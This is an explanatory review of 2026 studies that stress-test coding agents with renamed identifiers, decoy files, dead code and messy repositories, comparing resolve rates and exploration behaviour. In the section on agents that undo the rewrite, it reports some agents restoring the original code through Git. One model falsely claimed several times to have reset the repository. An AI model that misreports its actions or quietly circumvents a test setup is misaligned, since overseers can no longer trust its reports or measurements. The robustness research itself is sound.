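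The researchers say that the effect of SchrodingerRepo "consistently" carries over to question answering. This is true of the extra work the agents did, but only one of the two models gave noticeably worse answers. DeepSeek-v4-Flash's result shows that an agent can explain a renamed project almost as well as the original if it explores enough. This makes it less likely that invented names make code too hard to understand, at least for that model and those projects.

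### Renaming 900 identifiers in Java

Drăgoi's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology tested two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 25 tasks from SWE-rebench-V2, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. Eighteen tasks came from Yasson, a library that converts Java objects to and from JSON, and seven came from Google's Java library for its cloud storage service. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Codex ran on GPT-5.1-codex. Each agent attempted each version of a task ten times, but Codex attempted only 24 of the tasks.

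For each class or method, CodeCocoon gives GPT-5 mini the old name and some context, such as the method's code or the names of the class's fields. The model returns a ranked list of "semantically similar" names, and CodeCocoon uses the first one that doesn't clash with an existing name. It sends variables in batches, with their types and locations. In Parcel, `postage` might become `shippingFee`. CodeCocoon skips only a few percent of the eligible identifiers because it can't get a usable name for them.

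Each task had three rewritten versions. The first had new names. The second also had altered control flow, such as `for` loops turned into `while` loops, and the third also had reordered methods. The table gives the mean scores, out of 100.

| Version | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.67 | 87.55 |
| Names changed | 92.28 (+2.6) | 87.23 (−0.3) |
| Names and control flow changed | 91.25 (+1.6) | 88.80 (+1.3) |
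| Names, control flow and method order changed | 91.78 (+2.1) | 87.68 (+0.1) |

None of these differences in the mean was statistically significant, but a separate rank-based test found that Claude Code ranked higher on the version with all three changes than on the original. Drăgoi suggests that the agent explored the unfamiliar code more and therefore had more relevant code in view.

Nearly all of the 2.6-point gain after renaming comes from about six fewer runs failing to compile. A run scores zero if its code doesn't compile, which happened in 4.1% of Claude Code's runs on the original tasks (roughly ten runs) and 1.6% after renaming (roughly four). Among the runs that did compile, the average score was 93.56 before renaming and 93.58 after.

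The scores are the average share of tests that a patch passes, including all the tests that already passed before the agent began, rather than resolve rates. If only four of a task's 200 tests check the fix, a patch that compiles but fixes nothing would score 98. If renaming caused such a failure in ten more runs out of every 100, the resolve rate would fall by 10 points, but the average score would fall by only 0.2. Some other mistakes lower the score more, because a patch that leaves out a class the tests need may stop all of them from compiling. Even so, a loss as large as the one Chen and colleagues found could barely change these scores.

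### Did the files get new names too?

Drăgoi lists classes, methods and variables among the things he renamed, but doesn't mention files. The standard Java compiler rejects a public top-level class unless its file has the same name, so a public class called `ShippingFee` must be in `ShippingFee.java`. Since the renamed projects compiled, the files of renamed public classes must have new names too.

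The folders probably did not change. The documentation for JetBrains Research's *CodeCocoon-Plugin* lists moving a file to another folder as a separate transformation, and the thesis doesn't include it among those used. SchrodingerRepo, by contrast, changes folder names too.

CodeCocoon also leaves test classes, getters and setters unchanged. The test class `PostageTest` would keep its name after `Postage` became `ShippingFee`, so an agent that remembered the old name could follow the test to the renamed class. The changes covered only the files in the gold patch and their neighbours up to two steps away, so the agent could still recognise the project from the rest of its code.

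### Do the new names keep their meaning?

The results may differ because CodeCocoon's names keep the old meaning and SchrodingerRepo's do not. A reader can guess what `shippingFee` does, but `LedgerSuite` suggests a set of accounts, which could lead an agent away from a bug in a database query.

Experiments on short pieces of code make this plausible. Shen, Xi and colleagues (*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, 2026) gave models the same code with three kinds of new names: words of similar meaning, placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and names taken from unrelated code. The tasks included summarising the code and matching it to a description. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative or more misleading, and the models often answered according to the misleading names. The effect was smaller in a control task where the models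 could work out the answer from nearby code. The experiments used old models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, without tools, so misleading names should do less harm to an agent.

But the two renaming tools differ less sharply than `LedgerSuite` suggests. In the Django task, `db` became `storage_engine`, `models` became `object_models` and `fields` became `entries`. An experienced programmer could guess what kind of code was in those folders. Chen and colleagues describe their replacements as "semantically plausible", but a plausible name need not keep the original meaning, and they don't report how close the new names are to the old ones. The dictionary seems to mix near-synonyms with unrelated words.

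The two tools also choose names differently. SchrodingerRepo replaces each word the same way everywhere, so names that shared a word will normally still share one. CodeCocoon requests a new name for each class or method, which fits that code better but may remove the words that related names shared. For example, `Postage` and `PostageTable` could become `ShippingFee` and `DeliveryChart`, so an agent searching for the first would no longer find the second. If consistent wording mattered most, CodeCocoon should have caused more trouble than SchrodingerRepo.

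Another explanation is that much of what a model remembers about a library depends on the library's exact names. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data. Models had to update code from one version of Pydantic to the next without access to any files. When everything in the library's interface was renamed, 66 of 70 attempts by seven models ended with the same 24 of 79 tests passing. The models couldn't look up the new names, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an agent with access to a repository would recover.

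Both SchrodingerRepo and CodeCocoon remove exact names, but this probably hurts models more on SWE-bench Verified because they can recall much of it. On 110 newer issues, GPT-5.4-mini's resolve rate stayed at 17.27% when all four SchrodingerRepo changes were applied together. This result fits the memory explanation better than the idea that strange names always make bugs harder to fix.

### Other differences between the studies

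The two experiments differ in almost every other respect:

| | SchrodingerRepo, names changed | CodeCocoon, names changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | Java |
| Tasks | 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 25 from two projects |
| Agent software | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code and Codex |
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1-codex |
| Extent | Whole repository | Gold-patch files and their neighbours |
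| Method | Translation between agent and repository | Edits on disk |
| Measure | Share of issues resolved | Share of tests passed |
| Original score | 44.6% to 72.8% | 87.55 to 89.67 |
| Change | −7.4 to −6.0 | −0.3 to +2.6 |

Drăgoi attributes the agents' robustness to their ability to read the repository, run tests and correct their mistakes. That may explain why the agents did better than models that answer from a single prompt. It doesn't explain why their performance fell less than that of Chen and colleagues' agents, since mini-SWE-agent also lets a model read files and run tests. Recovery may be easier in Java, whose compiler catches wrong names before the program runs. The choice of tasks may also have mattered, because Drăgoi kept only tasks on which the agents had some success to begin with.

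The most similar models across the two studies are GPT-5.1 in one and GPT-5.1-codex in the other. After renaming, GPT-5.1 lost 7.4 points and GPT-5.1-codex lost 0.3. These drops are hard to compare because the models are different versions, ran in different software, and were scored on different measures.

Researchers could test whether the meaning of names matters by giving one agent the same issues with three different sets of names, made up of close synonyms, unrelated words and meaningless placeholders. SchrodingerRepo's translator could do this with a different dictionary for each set, leaving the files and tests unchanged. All three sets would remove the exact names that a model remembers, so if the agent's performance fell more with unrelated words than with synonyms, that would suggest it relies on what the names mean. Drăgoi proposes a related test with names chosen to confuse the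 agent, and thinks they might have a greater effect than his synonyms did.

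## What happens when the changes stay inside the files?

One of the 14 rewrites by Mahmud and colleagues renames local variables, and the other 13 rearrange a few lines of code or insert code that does nothing. These changes lowered the average resolve rate by 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the scaffold and benchmark, which is far less than renaming files did.

### The 14 rewrites

| Group | What the rewrites do |
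|---|---|
| Control flow and expressions (8) | Swap the branches of an `if`/`else`; turn a `for` loop into a `while` loop; unroll one pass of a `while` loop; split `if A and B` into nested `if`s; wrap a condition in `not not`; reverse a comparison; swap the two sides of an addition or similar operation; split a string in two |
| Local renaming (1) | Give a variable inside a function a new name |
| Inert insertions (5) | Wrap code in a condition that is always true; wrap it in a redundant error handler; add a block that never runs; add a string that nothing reads; add a method whose body never runs |

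Reversing comparisons and adding double negations would turn Parcel's `postage` function into this:

```python
def postage(total, weight, country):
    kilos = math.ceil(float(re.match(r"[\d.]+", weight).group()))
    if not not (MAX_KILOS < kilos):
        raise ValueError("parcel over 30 kg")
    if not not (60 < total):
        return surcharge(country)
    return BASE_FEE + PER_KILO * kilos + surcharge(country)
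```

An order of exactly 60 euros still incurs full postage, and the fix is now to change `60 < total` to `60 <= total`.

The renaming rule replaces a variable's name with a synonym from WordNet, a database of related English words, or with a made-up five-letter name if no synonym fits. It skips so many variables for safety that it would change nothing in `postage`. It skips `total`, `weight` and `country` because they are parameters, and `kilos` because it holds the result of a function call. The study therefore provides little evidence of how much agents depend on names.

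### How a text search goes wrong

Parcel has another bug. The function reads the number in a weight such as "900 g" but ignores the unit, so it treats the parcel as weighing 900 kg. Suppose a customer reports the error "parcel over 30 kg" for a 900 g parcel. An agent can search for that message, which appears only once in the original code, two lines below the bug.

Two of the rewrites interfere with this search. One splits the message, and the other copies it into an unrelated function:

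```python
# parcel/rates.py
    if kilos > MAX_KILOS:
        raise ValueError("parcel ov" + "er 30 kg")

# parcel/checkout.py
def thank(customer):
    label = "parcel over 30 kg"
    return "Thank you, " + customer
```

Python joins the two halves of the error message, so the customer sees the same error as before. But a search for the whole message no longer finds the line that raises the error. It finds `checkout.py` instead, which contains the message as a decoy string that nothing uses.

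A method name can become a decoy in the same way. If an issue complains about the `options()` method of the `Delivery` class, the rewrite can add a method of that name to `Route`:

```python
class Route:
    ...
    def options(self, *args, **kwargs):
        if False:
            result = []
            return result
```

A search for `def options` now returns both classes.

An agent can get past these obstacles easily. It can search for "30 kg" to find the split message, get the message's line number from a traceback, and see immediately from `if False` that a method does nothing. RepoMirage's decoy files are harder to dismiss because each one is nearly a full copy of the target.

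### How the sampler builds a variant

A program called a sampler decides at random which rewrites to apply and where. For each variant, it takes these steps:

1. It picks three of the 14 rewrites.
2. For each rewrite, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. It always includes the target files and never includes test files.
3. In each included file, it applies the rewrite to 70% of the places where the rewrite is safe, rounded up.
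4. If it has picked the dead string or the dead method, it uses up to five keywords from the issue. A language model extracts these in advance, taking literal strings for one rewrite and method names for the other.

The sampler also limits each keyword rewrite to ten files besides the target files. When the decoys were not limited, agents often noticed them and used Git to restore the original code.

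The rewrites targeted only about 7% of the lines of code in a typical task. Each variant uses three rewrites drawn from a set of 14, so about 40% of variants can contain a keyword decoy and about 21% include local renaming. Most variants therefore test only whether an agent can cope with altered or useless code near the bug.

The second step also weakens the decoys. The sampler always includes the target files, so it will usually plant a dead string in them too. A search for the keyword then returns the right file along with the wrong ones, even if the matching line in the right file is useless.

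### Why random rewrites give a lower bound

The sampler gets no feedback on the agent's performance, so it can't learn which variants reduce it. Mahmud and colleagues chose this design to get a lower bound on the damage a deliberate adversary could do with the same rewrites.

Let p₀ be the agent's chance of resolving an issue in the original repository and p_V its chance in variant V. The study estimates the average loss over random variants, p₀ − E[p_V]. An adversary who could try many variants on the agent would keep the one with the lowest p_V. The lowest value can't be higher than the average, so:

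p₀ − min p_V ≥ p₀ − E[p_V]

The adversary's advantage could be large or nonexistent. If an agent always solves half the variants and never solves the other half, its average is 50%, but an adversary who chooses the variants can reduce its score to zero. If the agent has a 50% chance of solving each variant, choosing gives the adversary no advantage. The study runs each variant only once, which makes the average more precise but leaves no way to distinguish these cases.

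The bound also assumes that the adversary knows which files the fix will change, as the sampler does. It isn't a lower bound on the effect of everyday refactoring, which doesn't target the site of a future bug or copy phrases from the bug's report. More varied rewrites can reduce success much more than fixed ones in at least one other task, finding security flaws. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell from 63.3% to 49.7% with fixed rewrites and to 36.8% with changes modelled on developers' own.

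### Results for four models in two scaffolds

Mahmud and colleagues used 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. They tested Qwen 3.6-27B, Claude Opus 4.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a fuller scaffold with separate search and editing tools and specialized subagents. For each of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, they ran every issue 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs.

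Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved all 54 issues. Some of those successes may have been lucky, so using them as the baseline could have exaggerated its drop. The researchers instead ran the original repositories again to get a new baseline. The sample still leaves out issues that Opus had failed, so the results may not hold for harder ones.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Resolved, original | Average drop in points | Model with the largest drop |
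|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.05% | 1.34 | MiniMax M2.5 (2.7) |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.88 | Qwen 3.6-27B (5.5) |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.35% | 1.88 | Claude Opus 4.5 (6.7) |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 | Kimi K2.5 (4.2) |

Resolve rates fell in 13 of the 16 combinations and rose by less than a point in the other three. The 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero in six combinations. The average drops are about as large as those Chen and colleagues found when they reordered definitions or rewrote code near the fix.

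A different model had the largest drop in each row. On Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent but 5.5 in OpenCode, while MiniMax's loss fell from 2.7 points to 0.5. The paper's original title, *A Jagged Frontier*, refers to this pattern, and the paper concludes that robustness depends on the model, scaffold and codebase together.

A single issue can change the rankings by robustness. MiniMax in OpenCode did 55 points better on the variants of an issue from Seaborn, a charting library, than on the original. Without that issue, its average drop on Verified would have been about 2.6 points, close to its result in mini-SWE-agent, instead of 0.5. The models' order by resolve rate was much more stable. It stayed the same in three of the table's four rows, and in the fourth, two models that had started 0.2 points apart swapped places.

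The largest drop also depends on a few issues. Three of the 26 Pro issues account for about two-thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop, and its average drop on the other 23 was about two points. The worst of the three, where Opus dropped 50 points, comes from Element Web, a chat program written mainly in TypeScript. The sampler rewrites only Python files, so it probably didn't touch the code the agent had to fix. Something other than harder code may therefore explain much of that drop.

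Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that the simpler scaffold is more robust. Their evidence is better on Pro, where the three models other than Opus lost an average of only about 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent. On Verified, the result depends entirely on Qwen, because the other three models lost more on average in mini-SWE-agent (1.7 points) than in OpenCode (0.7).

### Which rewrites matter to newer models

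Each variant mixes three rewrites, so these averages don't show which rewrites cause trouble. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) tested similar rewrites in fixed combinations on newer models. They planted 610 one-line faults in short Python programs and asked OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6, and Qwen 3.8, to find each fault only by reading the code.

The models found 98.2% to 99.9% of the faults in the original programs. Neither renaming variables nor adding dead code and distracting comments changed their accuracy by more than a point, although the additions made a typical program five times as long. Two combinations of changes that rewrote loops and added double negations lowered the accuracy of Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 by 2.1 to 3.8 points. Sol 6.1 stayed at 99.9% overall.

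When Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 missed a fault in a rewritten program that they had reliably found in the original, they identified a doubly negated condition as the fault about 70% of the time, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. They seem to have mistaken unusual code for faulty code. When they could run the programs, both models did about as well on the rewritten versions as on the originals.

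These losses are far smaller than those in Haroon and colleagues' study, which also used short programs and found that older models missed 78% of faults after the edits. But decoys that mislead a search can't have much effect here, because the model receives the whole program at once.

### Clean and messy versions of the same project

Ordinary codebases rarely contain `not not` or unused strings, but many have overlong functions and duplicated logic. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested the effect of such problems by making six pairs of repositories. Each pair had a cleaner and a messier version with the same architecture, dependencies and external behaviour. They measured cleanliness by counting violations of the coding rules in SonarQube, a tool made by SonarSource, where both researchers work.

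Coding agents made three pairs by degrading clean private projects and three by cleaning up public ones. To degrade a project, they merged helper functions into their callers, duplicated logic and added dead code. To clean one, they worked through SonarQube's list of violations, for instance by breaking up very long functions. They reran the project's tests as they went. Some changes moved code between files, so the paired versions differ in layout as well as style.

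Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 new tasks ten times on each version, for 660 runs. The task descriptions named no files or functions, and hidden tests checked the result from outside the program. The agent passed 91.3% of these tests on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones. As in Drăgoi's experiment, these figures are average shares of tests passed, and the share of tasks fully solved could differ more between versions.

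Cleaner code seemed to save the agent effort. It read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The drop in returns is the most convincing result because it appeared in all six pairs. The drop in tokens read is less certain. On six control tasks, where the code was the same in both versions, the agent read 3.8% more tokens in the cleaner projects, which gives some idea of how large a difference can arise by chance. Of the other 27 tasks, 11 took more tokens in the cleaner version.

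The saving came from the 14 tasks that required changes in several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens. On the 13 tasks centred on a single complicated function or class, it read 1.8% more, perhaps because the clean-up had spread the same logic over more places.

In two tasks, the effect of a clean-up depended on whether it made the relevant code easier to find. In Commons BCEL, a Java library for working with compiled code, the messier version handled every type of instruction inside two functions, each several hundred lines long. The cleaner version split each function into about ten named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In Genie, a system for running data-processing jobs, the clean-up added helpers around the relevant code but left that code unchanged. The agent had more to read but could not find its target more easily,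 and it used 8% more tokens.

Differences in comments don't appear to explain the savings. Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the comments in four of the pairs and ran the tasks again. In the two pairs where the amount of comments had differed most, the cleaner version had originally used about 1% more input tokens. After the change, it used 8.5% fewer in one pair and 18.0% fewer in the other. The other two pairs changed little.

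*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a later study of 465 pull requests written by agents, also links code quality to token use, here when agents review and fix a change. It reports that pull request size doesn't explain the link.

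## What do agents do differently in a rewritten repository, and what helps them?

Agents mostly respond to a rewritten repository by searching and reading more before they edit anything, even where the resolve rate hardly changes. It is harder to tell whether this extra work means the agents are struggling or the new layout simply requires it.

### Measuring how an agent moves between actions

Li and colleagues sort every shell command in a trajectory into one of three kinds. Searching and reading count as exploring, changing a file counts as editing, and running tests or other checks counts as testing. They then calculate how often one kind of action follows another:

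p(a → b) = (number of times b comes directly after a) ÷ (number of times any action comes directly after a)

Suppose an agent fixes Parcel's 60-euro bug in the original repository with four actions. It searches for "postage", reads `rates.py`, changes `>` to `>=` and runs the tests. Searching and reading both count as exploring. One of these two actions is followed by more exploring and the other by an edit, so each transition has a probability of 0.5. In the rewritten repository, the agent might search, then read the wrapper, the renamed file, a decoy and a JSON file before making the same edit and running the tests. Four of the five exploring actions are now followed by more exploring and one by the edit, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The share of actions before the first edit rises from 50% to 71%.

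Li and colleagues compared how GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved in the original and rewritten repositories. In the rewritten ones, both models spent a larger share of each run exploring before their first edit. After an exploration step, they were more likely to keep exploring and less likely to start editing. This happened on both the original bug-fixing tasks and the rebuilding tasks of RepoMirage-Extend.

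Li and colleagues call the pattern "exploration drift" and conclude that agents reach more of the repository but struggle to turn what they read into a fix. The transition figures can't show that agents struggle with this step. In the Parcel example, the agent did nothing wrong, but its figures still drifted. If an agent explores for n steps in a row and then edits, its probability of moving from exploring to editing is 1/n, so any repository that requires more reading will lower it. The longer exploration and the two changed probabilities are therefore largely the same finding. Li and colleagues also average over successful and failed runs, so their figures don't show whether the runs that drifted most were the ones that failed.

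The results for single tasks are more informative. When GPT-5 had to identify the file that a wrapper loads, it switched to or from testing more often, which suggests that it ran code to tell the real file from the decoys. When it had to restore missing JSON keys, it went back to exploring after a test much more often, probably to see how the code used each value when a check failed.

### Most of the extra actions go to exploration

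Chen and colleagues use a finer classification with six kinds of action: navigating, searching, reading, probing, editing and testing. Probing means running a small piece of code to see what it does. With all four of SchrodingerRepo's changes in place, agents took far more actions on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Actions, original | Actions, rewritten | Input tokens, original | Input tokens, rewritten |
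|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 33.1 | 178,000 | 466,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 | 19.8 | 66,000 | 234,000 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 46.2 | 99.8 | 1.05 million | 3.70 million |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 issues) | 51.0 | 92.4 | 1.14 million | 2.69 million |

Input tokens grow faster than actions because mini-SWE-agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. A run with twice as many steps can therefore use up to about four times as many input tokens.

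The first four kinds of action, all forms of exploration, accounted for 83.6% of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's extra actions and 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's. That is about 45 more exploratory actions per issue for DeepSeek and seven for GPT-5.4-mini. Probing made up 31.4% of DeepSeek's extra actions but only 3.7% of GPT-5.4-mini's, which were mostly reading (41.8%) and searching (33.1%).

Renaming alone produced nearly all of the increase for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, but less than half of it for GPT-5.4-mini. Rewording the issue made DeepSeek take 33% more actions, although its resolve rate barely changed.

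On one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 with the translated names, which was 33 short of the limit. It submitted the same patch both times. The issue reports that Django overwrites a method named `get_FOO_display()` when a programmer has defined their own version. In the original repository, the agent searched for `get_.*_display` under `django/db/models/` and found the file that creates the method. It saw that Django installs the method without checking whether one already exists, and added the check. With the translated names, the agent listed the Python files, looked through the folder tree and searched both source and test files before it opened the right one. It then read the surrounding code, the tests and the configuration, and set up a small reproduction of the bug. The case is extreme, since the average DeepSeek run only doubled in length,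 but it shows that an agent can still fix a bug when it can no longer find the right file quickly.

DeepSeek explored the most and kept the largest share of its successes, which leads Chen and colleagues to suggest that exploring more makes an agent more robust. But DeepSeek was also by far the strongest of the three models tested on all 500 issues, which could explain both facts. *CrossSWE* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several unmodified repositories, found that longer runs did not consistently do better. In its tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tended to locate the relevant code and start editing earlier than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash.

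Rewriting the repositories increased GPT-5.4-mini's actions by only 8% on the 110 newer issues, where its resolve rate stayed the same, compared with 76% on Verified. This suggests that much of the extra exploration on Verified made up for prior knowledge of those projects that the model could no longer use. However, the newer issues were also harder, and the model already took more actions on their original versions.

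### Does a successful fix cost more?

Averages over all runs can mislead because failing agents tend to keep going. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites an analysis of three agents in which failed runs were 12% to 82% longer than successful ones. If a rewrite causes more failures, the average run will get longer even if successful runs stay the same length.

Mahmud and colleagues deal with this by comparing only the runs that resolved the issue. On Verified, the cost of a successful run rose in all eight combinations of model and scaffold, by between 4.0% (Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent) and 22.9% (MiniMax M2.5 in OpenCode). All eight confidence intervals excluded zero. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode but hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent.

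This effect is more consistent than the small drops in resolve rate, but part of it is unavoidable because several of the rewrites insert code, so the same file takes more tokens to read. The number of steps on Verified never rose by more than 9.9%, and most combinations used more tokens per step, which fits this explanation.

Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent, by contrast, took 19.8% fewer steps on the rewritten Verified repositories, but wrote more than twice as many tokens per step. Its step count fell on every issue, by 6% to 39%. On Pro, it took only 1.3% fewer steps. Mahmud and colleagues describe Opus as compressing its trajectory. But the rewrites were random and affected some issues much more than others, so a drop on every Verified issue is surprising. An unnoticed difference between the two batches of runs, such as a change in how the provider served the model, could also have caused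 it.

Drăgoi's experiment on Java projects gives weaker evidence of extra exploration. When the code had new names, altered control flow and reordered methods, Claude Code read 15.7% more lines and ran 14.6% more searches, while Codex read 14.3% more lines and ran 13.5% more searches. Only Claude Code's increase in lines read was statistically significant (p = 0.048), based on 13 tasks with complete traces. Drăgoi made 18 such comparisons of tool use, so about one would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the rewriting had no effect. Claude Code also delegated some exploration to a subagent in about 80% of runs. The traces record each delegation as a single action, so much of its reading went uncounted.

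Average cost stayed within 7% of the original for both agents. Only a large effect would stand out, because cost can vary widely between runs of the same agent on the same task. In one set of ten Codex runs on a fully transformed Yasson task, every run got the same score, but token use ranged from 1.7 million to 19.1 million.

### How agents go wrong

Mahmud and colleagues read 20 trajectories from 14 issues to see what happened during the runs. They picked most of them because something unusual had happened, such as a large drop in success, and used a language model to help find eight by looking for signs of interference. The trajectories therefore show how a rewrite can cause trouble, but not how often it does.

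Some agents had trouble finding the code. In Open Library, a web catalogue of books, Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the issue and got back several unused strings that the sampler had added. In qutebrowser, a web browser, MiniMax M2.5 avoided the core files that looked strange and tried to learn what it needed from other parts of the project, which took longer.

Others spent effort on code that already worked. Opus 4.5 also came across always-true conditions in qutebrowser, worked out their values one by one, and then "fixed" them in its patch. These edits were harmless in principle, but each extra edit adds a risk of breaking something.

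An agent can also blame an odd-looking line for a mistake that lies elsewhere. After Kimi K2.5 changed the testing tool pytest, one of pytest's own tests failed. The code under test included a log message that the rewrite had split in two. Kimi decided that the split message had caused the failure, concluded that it was not responsible, and submitted an incorrect patch. Daxerer and colleagues saw a similar error in their short programs, where models mistook double negations for the bug.

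Some runs in rewritten repositories were long for reasons unrelated to the rewrite. Three models got stuck on a self-contradictory issue from the forum software NodeBB. Meeting the issue's requirements breaks an existing test, but the issue also forbids changing the tests. The models repeatedly edited their code, ran tests and reread the issue. In one successful run, the agent encountered the same failing test and left its code as it was.

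### Agents that undo the rewrite

Sometimes an agent noticed the rewrite and undid it. In another qutebrowser run, MiniMax M2.5 decided that the code looked obfuscated and checked the commit history, Git's record of changes. The latest commit had added all the strange code, so MiniMax restored the earlier version and made its fix there. Qwen 3.6-27B tried the same on the charting library Matplotlib, but wrongly reported several times that it had reset the repository before it eventually did so.

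Undoing the rewrite might be sensible for a developer, but it distorts the experiment, because the researchers record a result for the variant although the agent solved the issue in the original code. If a share r of runs undo the rewrite and then do as well as on the original, the measured drop is only (1 − r) times the real one. If a quarter of runs did this, a real drop of four points would be measured as three. Mahmud and colleagues limited the number of decoys for this reason, but a limit only makes the rewrite less conspicuous. Opus 4.5 repeatedly read rewritten code in the Requests library without remarking on it, so detection also varies from run to run.

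A commit that contains the rewrite can leak information too. In a set like RepoMirage, where nearly all the changes are near the target file, a list of recently changed files would lead the agent to the right folder. Experimenters can prevent both problems by giving the agent a repository whose history starts with the rewritten version. The agent can then no longer consult the project's real history, which developers often use to understand a bug, so a fair comparison would require removing the original version's history as well.

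SchrodingerRepo's renaming is harder to undo because it isn't stored in the files. An agent still sees the translated names whichever commit it restores.

### What a structural hint proves

If agents fail because they can't organise what they read, a description of the repository's structure should help them. Li and colleagues tested this on RepoMirage-Extend by starting each task with a hint that someone has deliberately altered the repository. The hint describes all the rewrites in general terms: the renamed files and their decoys, the wrapper packages, the proxy chains and the JSON files. It also gives the file prefixes `proxy_` and `dependency_`.

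The hint is the same for every task and doesn't identify the real file, the missing import or the missing key. With it, GPT-5's success rate rose from 11.11% to 81.94% at completing proxy chains (from 16 of the 144 tasks to 118), from 35.92% to 60.56% at identifying the runtime target, and from 36.80% to 61.81% at recovering constants. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained about 25 points at identifying the runtime target and about 28 at recovering constants.

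The proxy-chain result shows that GPT-5 could already trace these chains but didn't know that they existed or how they worked. In Parcel, an agent without the hint learns only that `proxy_h92.py` is empty and that it should restore it. With the hint, the agent also learns that the file is one link in a four-layer chain leading to a library, so it can list every file that starts with `proxy_`, match up the names and write the missing line.

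Li and colleagues take the gains as evidence that agents fail to turn the files they have seen into a usable understanding of the repository's structure. The hint does describe that structure, but it also explains the artificial rules behind it. Experience with ordinary software would not lead an agent to expect four files that only pass on Python's `re` module. A low score without the hint may therefore reflect the strange layout more than the agent's ability to understand a normal project.

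A better test would give the hint to agents fixing the original bugs in all 500 rewritten repositories. If GPT-5's resolve rate rose from 49.0% back to about 65.0%, most of its loss would have come from not recognising the scheme. A second group of agents could receive an irrelevant description of the same length, to check that any gain comes from the hint's content.

### Exploring first and editing later

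RepoAnchor, Li and colleagues' own remedy, has the agent work out the structure for itself. It splits each task between two agents:

1. The first agent explores and must not solve the task. It picks the most relevant folder, reads the files there, works out which file uses which, and runs small checks that load the code the way the program does. It writes its findings to a file called `INSTRUCTION.md`, under fixed headings for the files it read, how they are related and what remains unclear.
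2. The second agent receives the original task and this file. It makes the edits and runs the tests. Its prompt warns that the summary may contain mistakes, so it can check anything doubtful.

RepoAnchor improved the results of all four models tested on all four Extend tasks. It helped more than the hint did on the multi-file bug fixes, which makes sense because the first agent's summary is about the particular issue, while the hint describes only the general scheme.

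Li and colleagues attribute RepoAnchor's gain to separating exploration from editing, but RepoAnchor differs from the baseline in two other ways. It uses two agent runs instead of one, so part of the gain may come from the extra work. The first agent is also told not to trust file names "or the other surface patterns" and to look for evidence from running code, which is useful advice in a repository full of decoys. Giving a single agent the same advice and the combined budget would show how much the separation itself contributes.

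An agent given this advice may not follow it. In the summary for the Django forms task, GPT-5 reported that it could not import the whole `django.forms` package because some dependencies were missing. Some of what it listed as runtime evidence was a description of the wrapper's code, which it could have written by reading the code without running it.

### Adding call and inheritance links as comments

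Two other studies from 2026 tested whether structural information helps agents find code in ordinary repositories rather than rewritten ones. Both used controls that the RepoMirage experiments lack.

In *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added the information to the code itself. Their tool, CodeAnchor, analyses a Python project without running it and writes a comment above each function or class listing its relations to the rest of the code. In Parcel, the comment above `postage` would name its caller in `checkout.py` and the function it calls, `surcharge`. The researchers first offered these links through a separate tool, but in a pilot on 20 tasks the agent seldom used it and relied on text search instead.

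Codex, running GPT-5.1-codex, worked on 274 issues from SWE-bench Lite and all 500 from SWE-bench Verified. It only had to name the places to change, and its prompt didn't mention the comments. A run counted as a success if the first five functions the agent named included every function the gold patch changes.

| | Lite, plain | Lite, with links | Verified, plain | Verified, with links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
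| All functions in the first five | 83.2% | 85.4% | 61.9% | 63.1% |
| All files in first place | 91.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Tool calls per issue | 35.3 | 33.7 | 42.4 | 40.9 |
| Input tokens per issue | 406,000 | 446,000 | 567,000 | 618,000 |

With the links, the agent found functions slightly more often and in slightly fewer steps, but used 9% to 10% more input tokens. Adding further comments about data flow and configuration brought no gain on Lite and raised the increase in input tokens to 30.5%.

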